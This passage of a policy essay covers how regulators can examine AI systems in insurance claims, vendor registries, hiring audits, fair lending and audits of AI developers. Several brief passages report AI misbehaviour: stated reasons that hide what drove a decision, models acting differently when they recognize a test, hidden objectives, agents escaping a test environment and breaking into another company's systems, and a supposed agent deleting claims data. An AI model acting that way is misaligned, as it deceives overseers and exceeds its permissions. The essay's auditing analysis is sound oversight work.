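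If the examiner runs both drafts of 400 claims through the model once, the examiner should expect the model to decide about 52 claims differently depending on the draft. The model would deny only the informal version in about 36 of them and only the formal version in about 16. McNemar's test uses only the claims where the two decisions differ. If writing style made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

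Repeated runs also show how consistently the model decides a claim. If it denies the same claim in 12 of 20 runs, the customer's result depended partly on luck, and the NAIC's bulletin warns insurers against arbitrary decisions. Liu replies that two human adjusters may also reach different decisions on an identical claim. The examiner could check how often adjusters disagree by giving several of them the same files.

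The matched-input test has a weakness, which is that the examiner must already suspect writing style. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for features to test. They had a language model read 30 applications and propose features that might affect decisions. They then tested each feature on progressively larger sets of matched pairs, using a stricter threshold because they were testing many features. They applied the method to seven models from 2025 on hiring, lending and university admissions tasks. The method found known effects of gender and race, as well as effects that earlier researchers had not looked for, including those of writing formality and English proficiency.

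In the hiring task, most of the effects that did not appear in the models' reasoning were between three and five percentage points, and those involving gender or race favored women and Black candidates. About a third of the effects across all the tasks had margins of error that included zero, so some may not be real. The method also can't determine whether an effect is unlawful. Still, it partly solves the problem in premise 2 that an examiner has to know where to look.

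### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

A language model can give a reason for every decision, either in the letter or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. These reasons often leave out something that changed the answer, so an examiner cannot skip much of the testing by relying on them.

In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to a question and checked whether the model mentioned the suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Both models date from early 2025, and results for newer ones may differ.

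Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. Where that sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, though either explanation would look acceptable in a file by itself.

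Other evidence favors written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model might need it to calculate a complicated payout, but not to make a simple decision to pay or deny. The same paper cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

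An examiner can test the model's stated reason for a decision. In the kitchen claim, the reason given in the letter is a leak that began in March. The examiner can delete the note about the damp patch and run the claim again many times. If the model now pays on nearly every run, the note caused the denial. If it still denies the claim just as often, something else did. Adjusters can also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but an examiner can't test them this way because they would remember the note.

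### What deeper access adds

Researchers sort auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, they also get the model's weights, architecture and activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

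*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the records around a model: logs, prompts, retrieved documents and agent actions. A company that uses another firm's model typically has these records, while an outside regulator typically starts with only inputs and outputs. An insurance examiner has more access than such a regulator because they can demand whatever the insurer has.

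In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of these resources helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see.

| What the auditor had to do | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
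| Detect when a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer |

These results suggest that an examiner running the matched-claims test would lose little by not seeing inside the model, though the fairness result comes from small models and artificial data. The manipulation result is a warning that an insurer running the test alone could substitute answers from a better-behaved system, so examiners should run the test themselves or watch it. They can also take sworn testimony from the staff who ran it, which few AI auditors can do.

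Seeing more of the model sometimes made the auditors less accurate on kinds of lies they had not trained on. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) treats readings from inside a small language model as evidence to check rather than as trusted explanations, and it pairs some of those readings with the wrong case as a control. But some things may be very hard to find from outside. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

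Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, so good results on artificial cases may be misleading. An examiner can make a test harder to recognize by making small changes to real claims and running them through the system that handles everyday work.

Outside insurance, auditors mostly get the access that developers choose to give them. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. In an insurance examination, the examiner sets the questions and the company can't edit the report.

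### Drift, silent updates and agents

Any test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best gave state regulators a presentation on how AI systems change after an insurer adopts them. He described three kinds of system:

- Predictive AI scores or sorts things, such as claims that may be fraudulent. Its accuracy can drift as the world changes.
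- Generative AI writes summaries and letters. It can sound confident when it is wrong, and its behavior can change when the vendor updates the underlying model.
- Agentic AI acts, for example by updating a record and then issuing a payment. One error can lead to others before anybody intervenes.

Imsirovic thought the risk depends on five things rather than on these labels: how important the decision is, how much the system can do on its own, whether the insurer can explain a particular result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer relies on someone else for the system.

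Drift is usually gradual. Imsirovic told regulators to look for actions a company took after detecting it, such as changing a threshold or adding human review. According to the NAIC's minutes, a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

An update can change a model's results overnight. He warns in his slides that vendor updates can "materially alter system behavior without triggering internal governance review". Suppose an update on October 1 raises the error rate in denial letters from 2% to 10%. A random sample from the whole year would show an error rate of about 4%, which is under the 7% tolerance. An examiner who knew the date of the update could sample the two periods separately. But Exhibit C of the NAIC's questionnaire has no field for a history of changes, only for the current version, the implementation date and the date of the last test.

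An insurer could detect unannounced updates to the system by running the same old claims, with known answers, through it every week and checking for sudden changes in its output. The examiner could ask for the results, which would be better evidence of monitoring than a written policy.

The system can also change while the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests of simulated cyberattacks, in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer that gave its model more time, better tools or wider permissions could also change the risk. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, so an examiner needs a record of the whole setup along with the model's version number.

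Agents make that record more important. The draft is the main thing to keep when a model only drafts a letter, but when an agent handles a claim, the examiner needs a log of every step, including what the agent looked up, what it changed and what permission it had. Imsirovic would want proof that the company can stop an agent and reverse what it has done. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department raised the worse possibility that an agent trying to be helpful could permanently delete claims data to free up storage. That would also destroy the evidence an examiner needs, unless the insurer kept the logs somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

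Imsirovic said in August that insurers' AI agents were still mostly in early pilots, and that most of those he saw did low-stakes work such as answering common questions. This may soon change. Allstate expects to release an agent early in 2027 for customers who would rather have a machine handle their transactions (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). One survey Imsirovic cited found that, across the economy, the number of servers through which agents can make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

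When he asks insurers how they govern their AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he has not seen much documentation to support this. He suggested that regulators ask for an example in which a person challenged the system's result and changed it.

### When the law requires a reason

Many conduct rules don't depend on why a company did something, such as paying late or denying a claim that the policy covers. Examiners can't observe an adjuster's thinking, but they have still found violations by looking at what the adjuster did. Testing for discrimination can work the same way. The method Cen and colleagues propose for finding less discriminatory alternatives doesn't require access to the disputed model. They note that it also applies to decisions in which people take part, if the auditor measures the final decision.

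This argument holds for most of what examiners do. An insurer can even correct a fault it doesn't understand by withdrawing the model and having people reconsider the claims. But the argument doesn't cover some legal duties, which concern the reasons for a decision.

For insurance claims, the most important duty is to explain a denial. Under the NAIC's model act on claims settlement, an insurer that denies a claim must promptly give the customer a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis for the denial. Federal law gives people who are refused credit a similar right to the specific reasons. Medicare Advantage plans must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, so an auditor has to know what the decision was based on. Claims of intentional discrimination also depend on motive, and Cen and colleagues mention that some lawyers have considered bringing them against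 models whose written reasoning seems to express intent. That reasoning would be poor evidence for either side because it often omits what changed the answer.

An "accurate" explanation of a denial could mean one that the policy and the facts support, or one that describes what led to the decision. An examiner can use the file to check whether the policy and the facts support the explanation. The denial letter for the kitchen leak fails this check because the leak did not begin in March. It is much harder to establish what led to the decision if the model made it. The insurer's best answer is that the adjuster made the decision after checking the model's reason against the notes and the policy. To rely on that answer, the insurer would need records showing that the adjuster opened the notes and had time to read them.

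## Models supplied by outside vendors

The home insurer in the burst-pipe example could give an examiner its prompts, its logs and its adjusters' edits. But if it rented the language model from another company, it probably couldn't explain how that company had trained the model, and it might not be able to run last year's version. Laura Panesso of Verisk, which sells data and models to insurers, told regulators in February that there are likely hundreds of such vendors and potentially thousands, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). When the model belongs to a vendor rather than the licensed insurer, the regulator may lack the access that premise 1 assumes, and the insurer may lack the control over its system that premise 6 assumes.

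### The insurer's liability and the vendor's records

An insurer can't escape a conduct law by blaming its vendor, but it has only limited control over a model that the vendor runs. It can usually produce records of its own use. It can correct the model only by changing the instructions, overruling the results or dropping the model, and it can explain only what the vendor has told it.

The NAIC's bulletin advises insurers to close this gap by contract. It says they should obtain, where available, the right to audit the vendor or see an independent auditor's report, and a promise that the vendor will cooperate with regulators' inquiries. An examiner who wants the vendor's test results then asks the insurer, which asks the vendor. A vendor that refuses has broken its contract, but the insurer may not want to sue a company whose model it uses every day.

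Under the model examination law, a department can also examine the vendor, though it may need a court's help if the vendor is in another state. Regulators have found it easier to pressure the vendor's customers. Jason Lapham of Colorado's insurance division chairs the NAIC working group on outside vendors. He said in August 2025 that regulators rarely have trouble getting information about models from insurers but often do with vendors, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). Colorado had asked a large vendor for customary information and received nothing, so the division drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using that vendor. The vendor soon sent the information, and the division dropped the bulletin. The threat presumably worked because the vendor wanted to keep its customers in Colorado.

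Insurers and regulators disagree about how common it is for insurers to have trouble getting information from vendors. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said in August that its members had not reported such trouble. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department said that insurers don't see the vendors' data sets or the details of their models. Both comments are in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Both could be true, because an insurer may be satisfied with less information than a regulator needs.

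### When the insurer can't get the terms it needs

A large insurer can often bargain with model vendors, and one that finances a model can insist on audit rights. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told the NAIC that a claims software company, which the Federal Trade Commission investigated in 2003, had said that insurers had great economic power over it and had paid $500,000 to $600,000 for custom software.

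A small insurer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or do without the model. It can still test the model from outside by comparing predictions with results, but it has few results to compare. Suppose it insures 8,000 homes, and the vendor's model predicts 12 claims a year from the homes with an unusual type of roof. Even if the prediction is right, chance could produce anywhere from 6 to 19 claims. If the true average were 18, the insurer would probably not notice the error in the first year. A vendor with 40 such customers would almost certainly notice it, because it would see about 720 claims where its model had predicted 480.

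Asking small insurers to rely on their own checks of vendors' models is a weak safeguard. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, a trade group, argues that this approach is the most efficient way for small and mid-size companies to get new technology. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, would rather have vendors register with regulators, so that small companies can rely on the vendors' models too. Ommen's argument is better, provided that someone reviews what the vendors submit.

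Even a big insurer may have little bargaining power with a large AI company that supplies a general-purpose model, because insurers are probably a small part of that company's business. The insurer may also buy an underwriting assistant from a software firm that built it on the AI company's model, and the software firm can't pass on audit rights it never got from the AI company.

The insurer could ask the AI company only for notice before the model changes, continued access to old versions and permission for examiners to run tests. These terms would meet most of an examiner's needs without exposing the training data. If the company refused, the examiner could still use the insurer's records to decide whether a denial was lawful, but might never learn whether the old version would have denied similar claims. An insurer could avoid this problem by running a model with downloadable weights on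 its own computers and keeping every version it used.

### The NAIC's proposed registry

The NAIC's working group is designing a way for regulators to deal with vendors directly. Its first draft was *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (NAIC, 2025). After receiving 23 comment letters, many of them against compulsory registration, the group agreed in March to start with pricing and underwriting and to call the scheme a registry (NAIC, *2026 Summer National Meeting*, 2026). The new draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (NAIC, 2026), came out on July 8.

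| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before an insurer may use the product | Voluntary |
| Filing the model or data | If the state asks, for example because of complaints or an opaque method | With the insurer's filing or separately, as the regulator requests |
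| Targeted evaluation of a vendor | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| If the vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may bar insurers from using the model or data |

Under the July draft, a vendor is any person or company that develops, maintains or distributes models or data for these uses, has no insurance license and doesn't carry the insurance risk itself. A vendor that registers would give the NAIC the names of its owners and responsible officers, a description of how it governs its models and data, and a list of the insurers that bought them. It would also explain how consumers can see and correct their records. When regulators asked for more, such as change logs or the results of bias tests, it would have to answer within a set time.

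Each year, a senior leader at the vendor would attest that its controls work and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The vendor would also report material changes to a model, which would help examiners catch updates that might otherwise go unannounced.

Registration is voluntary, but a state could demand information about any model an insurer uses, even if the vendor has not registered. If the vendor refused, the state could bar every insurer in the state from using the model for pricing or underwriting. This would turn Colorado's threat into a standard procedure. In states that can review an insurer's rates but not a vendor's model, the insurer would have to show that the model produces sound rates.

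Registration would not mean approval of the model. In July, Anthony Habayeb of the AI governance company Monitaur said that the draft read more like a store of documents than an active review, and Lapham agreed. Lapham had no settled answer on whether NAIC staff would judge the quality of a vendor's controls or only check that the documents were there. The registry would therefore depend heavily on premise 5, that governance documents are evidence of how a system behaves.

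The narrower scope also leaves out claims handling. The July draft would not cover the model that underestimated repair costs for old cars or the one that denied the burst-pipe claim, even if a vendor supplied them. In February, Caleb Huntington of Massachusetts pointed out that the discussion was neglecting health insurers' reviews of treatment. Lapham agreed that regulators have heightened concerns about those reviews, and he has said that later phases may cover other uses.

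It is also unclear whether general-purpose models are in scope. In August 2025, Klarkowski asked whether regulators wanted jurisdiction over Google, Amazon's cloud business and ChatGPT, and the NAIC minutes record no definite answer. The July definitions cover only models built for insurance pricing or underwriting, which seems to exclude general-purpose language models. But the definition of data includes the output of other vendors' models. If an insurer used a language model to summarize inspection reports and fed the summaries into a pricing model, a regulator could argue that the AI company was a data vendor.

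The working group received 11 comment letters on the July draft and hoped to finalize it in time for the NAIC's fall meeting, which had a session on it scheduled for November 16. Even after the NAIC adopts a framework, states will have to put it into practice, and some may need new laws to protect vendors' secrets.

### What insurers, vendors and consumer representatives want

Insurers objected strongly to the first draft. In February, Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association called it unworkable and feared that vendors with many customers outside American insurance would refuse to comply, leaving insurers without the vendors' tools. *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026) argued on behalf of life insurers that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the NAIC's bulletin already covered vendors. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein,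 2026) reports that several commenters also questioned whether insurance departments have legal authority to regulate vendors directly.

By August, Abbott considered the narrower draft a meaningful improvement, but she doubted that registration would be voluntary in practice. Her association doesn't want insurers to lose a useful model because its vendor won't register or disclose proprietary information. But if a state couldn't bar a model, it could do little about a vendor that ignored its requests.

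Some vendors like the idea of a registry. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which analyzes property for insurers, prefers one national registry to different rules in each state. He also likes filing directly with regulators, because ZestyAI could show them its whole method without revealing it to its customers. But he wants a state to give written notice and time to fix the problem before it bars a model, and he doesn't think a vendor should have to file in a state that protects vendors' secrets less well than insurers'.

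Rehor also objects to the annual attestation, because ZestyAI doesn't control which rating plan an insurer puts a score into and so can't swear that every use is lawful. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that regulators need vendors to take responsibility because vendors have far more staff. Rehor proposed a compromise in which vendors attest to the product they license and insurers attest to how they use it. That seems fair, since an insurer might lawfully use a roof score to decide which houses to inspect and then unlawfully use it to refuse cover.

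Confidential filing could leave the regulator knowing more about a model than the insurer that has to validate it and take responsibility for it. McKenney considers the arrangement useful because vendors can withhold information from insurers and still give regulators what they need. But a regulator who found a fault in a confidential filing would have to tell insurers enough to correct their prices, and the July draft doesn't explain how.

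Consumer representatives want a stronger scheme. Eversman asked in July why registration shouldn't be compulsory if it helps both regulators and insurers. She also wants regulators to have access to claims software. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared compulsory registration to the forms that vendors already fill in for new clients. He warned that consumers often suffer when a problem involves two companies.

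McKenney replies that the alternatives would probably need new laws, which might differ from state to state, while regulators can set up a voluntary registry now. That is a good reason to start with one, but vendors with poor controls have the least incentive to join. Lapham expects insurers to encourage vendors to register, which will work only if insurers are willing to give up a cheap or accurate model when its vendor won't register.

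### Advisory organizations as a precedent

Insurance regulators have long supervised one kind of shared supplier, the advisory organization. Advisory organizations collect loss data from many insurers, use it to estimate future claims costs, and write standard policy forms. The best known is ISO, which belongs to Verisk. In its December draft, the NAIC groups advisory organizations with insurers as licensees that a department can examine. An examiner who doubts an advisory organization's figures can therefore examine the organization itself.

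Advisory organizations also have a reason to accept regulation. Competitors that pool data to help set prices risk breaking antitrust law, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act limits that risk only where states regulate the business. A company that sells one insurer a roof-scoring model doesn't need the same protection.

Ommen says that some model vendors have been filing in Iowa as advisory organizations when they aren't, so he must either revoke their registrations or find an alternative. Arizona has created a separate category for data and model vendors. New Hampshire and Nevada let vendors without a license file models in the electronic system for rate filings, so that insurers can refer to those models. Christian Citarella of New Hampshire's insurance department says that vendors seem to value the approval.

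The precedent fits a specialist like ZestyAI fairly well, because ZestyAI makes its product for insurers, can describe its method in a filing, and would lose business if states barred its model. The precedent fits the developer of a general-purpose model badly. That developer might lose little revenue if it lost insurance customers in a few states, and its model also serves hospitals, banks and employers, which insurance examiners know little about and have no authority over.

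An examiner would also learn less from licensing the developer, because a language model's answers depend on the insurer's instructions and documents, while an advisory organization's table of claims costs is the same whichever insurer uses it. In the burst-pipe example, an examination of the AI company might have found nothing wrong. A firm that turns a general-purpose model into an insurance product is a closer equivalent to an advisory organization, because it writes the instructions and can test the results on insurance cases. For the underlying model, regulators would have to rely on audits of AI developers.

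### One fault at forty insurers

Examiners who look at one insurer at a time can also miss a fault in a shared model. Suppose a vendor supplies the faulty repair-estimating model to 40 insurers, each with 50,000 car claims a year. The model underpays 0.6% of claims, so it underpays 12,000 customers in total, all with cars more than twenty years old.

Suppose examiners visit all 40 insurers and draw the NAIC's usual first sample of 109 claim files from each. About 34 of the 40 examinations would find one wrong estimate or none. The chance that any of the 40 would find the four errors needed to trigger a second sample is about 16%. But the 40 samples together would contain about 26 wrong estimates. Anyone who saw them together would suspect the model, because all 26 would be for old cars, which make up only 3% of claims.

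Departments would rarely examine so many of a vendor's customers at once, so the real odds are worse. Complaints may not help either, because an insurer's complaint index stays the same when its competitors have the same fault. The states could instead examine the vendor jointly, as they did with Unum. They already jointly examine national advisory organizations through the NAIC.

| | Joint examination of the vendor | Separate examinations of its customers |
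|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model, its tests and any results kept from all customers | One insurer's files and staff at a time |
| Likely to miss | What each insurer did with the output | Faults too rare to stand out in one sample |
| Power to compel | Uncertain unless the vendor has a license | Clear |
| Restitution | Can identify the kinds of customers affected | Can order the insurer to pay them |
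| Burden on the vendor | One set of requests | The same requests many times |

A joint examination can't replace every examination of a customer. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department described a vendor that compiled traffic violations from several states. States differ on which violations an insurer may count against a driver, and insurers used the data without understanding what Nevada allowed. An examiner who checked only whether the vendor had copied the records correctly could have missed the problem.

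For the repair model, the states could use a joint examination to find the fault and then have each insurer search its own records for old cars and pay the difference. This would take far less work than 40 full examinations. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association has suggested having an auditor certify the vendor instead. One audit could then serve every customer, but if the vendor chose the auditor and the scope, the audit might not cover old cars.

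Neither draft of the framework provides for a joint examination. The registry would help by showing regulators which insurers use a model, but a vendor would promise only to answer requests for information. In July, Raymond Guzman of Maryland's insurance department asked whether one state would see another's responses to a vendor's filing. Lapham wasn't sure that the framework covered this. If it doesn't, one state could find a fault in a model and bar it, and regulators in other states where insurers use the model might never learn why.

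## What it would take to examine AI outside insurance

Colorado could put pressure on a model vendor because the vendor's customers need a license from the state to sell insurance. An employer doesn't need a license to screen job applicants with software. A regulator who wanted to examine that software could already copy insurance examiners' methods, but would usually need a new law to get the examiners' powers.

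### Methods to copy and powers to legislate

Anyone, including a researcher or consultant, can use the methods of market conduct examinations: draw separate samples from small groups, divide complaints by the number of decisions, run matched applications through a system, and publish a report that lists every test and its result. But these methods require evidence that often only the firm has. An auditor can't draw a random sample of rejected applicants without a complete list of them, and a firm that provides the list voluntarily can leave some applicants out.

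| Power | What it lets an insurance examiner do | What an auditor without it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| License | Threaten to stop the company doing business | Rely on fines or bad publicity |
| Compulsory access | Demand records and question staff under oath | Accept what the firm offers, or test from outside |
| Confidentiality | Read trade secrets without exposing them | Negotiate a contract, and perhaps lose the papers to a subpoena |
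| Fees | Bill the company for specialists | Find a sponsor, or work for the company |
| Restitution | Have the company find and repay the people it harmed | Publish the finding and hope that someone sues |
| Conduct law | Cite the rule that a file breaks | Choose a standard, which the firm can reject |

A contract can replace some of these powers. A firm can agree to open its records, protect the auditor's notes and pay the bill. But it can refuse to sign, or decline to renew after a bad report. The contract also won't normally give anything to the customers or applicants whom the system harmed.

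### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

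The auditor reports an adverse impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

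Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rates were about the same among the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

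No one can tell how many of the other employers broke Local Law 144. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, so two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Insurers also decide which of their models are high-risk, but an examiner can ask for the full inventory and challenge the ratings. As Wright and colleagues point out, Local Law 144 gives the city's enforcement agency no power to investigate on its own initiative.

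The audits that employers did publish looked good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the first 13 reports, 96% were above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result had a reason to hide it, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

Missing data can also make a ratio look better than it is. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once they accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing.

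New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

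The agency has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would be closer to an insurance examination. But as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Fair-lending examinations

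Fair-lending supervision is the closest parallel to a conduct examination. Federal law has banned discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and for most of that time lenders have used algorithms to decide who gets credit. Regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine lenders routinely, even without suspecting discrimination. By contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, almost always waits for a complaint.

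Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders try to prevent discrimination in practice. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a team responsible for this. Lenders typically rate each model by its risk to consumers, check its variables for proxies for protected traits, and test the riskiest models for unequal outcomes, often using race inferred from surnames and addresses. If they find a disparity, many look for a less discriminatory model.

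The interviewees said examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said the firm looked for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Another interviewee had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers wouldn't do it unless required to. That is one person's view, but it suggests that the power to examine isn't enough by itself. Fair-lending examiners expect to see discrimination tests, while most insurance departments haven't yet decided which tests to ask for.

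The testing has serious weaknesses. Regulators have never set a numerical standard, and one engineer doubted that any two institutions they had seen test the same way. Executives can reject a fairer model if they think it costs too much, and some firms accept no loss of performance. Most lenders look for fairer models by removing one variable at a time, which several interviewees considered useless for complex models. A few lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

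Many lenders also withhold the test results from the people who build the models, for fear that using racial data in development would be illegal. One engineer said developers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Others said much of their work went into documents justifying a disparity to the regulator. This is more evidence against premise 5, since a well-documented search for alternatives may not have been a serious one.

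Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from state regulators or smaller lenders, and the people they did interview may have described their own work favorably. Outsiders can't easily check their accounts because fair-lending examinations are confidential.

The system also depends on who runs the regulator. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB said it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics, and later removed disparate impact from its main regulation on credit discrimination. Courts have consistently held that the underlying statute still covers disparate impact. But lenders that ran the tests to satisfy examiners now have much less reason to continue.

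### Who audits the AI developers

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers. It will apply from 2028 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, also calls for outside auditors.

Two developers have announced broader access for outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments".

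| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor sees | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market conduct examination | The state | Whatever records it demands | Usually the report, but not the working papers |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Data on how the tool treated past candidates | A summary of the results |
| Fair-lending examination | The regulator | The lender's records and staff | Normally nothing |
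| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | A summary and the report, with the developer's redactions |
| White House accord | The company | No published terms yet | No published terms yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | METR's reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can narrowly redact |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | What the agreed scope covers | Their own reports, which OpenAI can redact and ask to delay |

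The Illinois law gives auditors good access but a weak standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers a list of required subjects. The auditor checks whether the developer has done so. Since the developer writes the framework, it can make compliance easier by promising less. The audit is also limited to catastrophic risks, so, like the incident-reporting laws in California and New York, it wouldn't cover wrongly denied insurance claims.

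Illinois may learn less than the auditor. The state receives the redacted report, and DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they operate in Illinois. This gives the state a little of the leverage of a license, though filing is much easier than earning approval.

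Under the White House accord, an auditor judges whether a company's internal controls work and reports to an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but a company that ignored it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

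Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, and METR may see more of how Anthropic works than a visiting insurance examiner sees of an insurer. But a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides how to respond and could presumably end the arrangement.

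### Examining a hiring tool

Suppose a city gives its employment agency the powers of an insurance department. The agency examines an employer that used a leased tool to screen 20,000 applicants in a year. The tool marks down applicants with career gaps.

| Applicants | Number | Advanced by the tool | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a career gap | 9,500 | 3,040 | 32% |
| Men with a gap | 500 | 40 | 8% |
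| Women without a gap | 8,000 | 2,560 | 32% |
| Women with a gap | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |

Overall, the tool advances 30.8% of men and 27.2% of women, an impact ratio of 0.88. An auditor working under Local Law 144 would report that ratio and would not have to examine the tool further.

The *unit of review* is one screening decision, along with the application, the tool's score and version, and what the recruiter did next. A computer can count all 20,000 decisions, so the examiner doesn't need a sample to calculate the rates. Sorting the decisions by features of the application, or running matched applications through the tool, could reveal the effect of career gaps.

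The examiner uses the *sample* to judge whether the rejections were justified. The examiner draws 100 rejected applicants with gaps and 100 without, and asks recruiters who can't see the scores to check them against the advertised requirements. Suppose 30 of the first group and ten of the second were qualified. Any screening tool will reject some qualified people when there are too few jobs, but here the share of rejected applicants who were qualified is three times as high among those with gaps. The tool rejected 2,300 people with gaps, so about 690 of them were qualified, with a margin of error from roughly 480 to 900.

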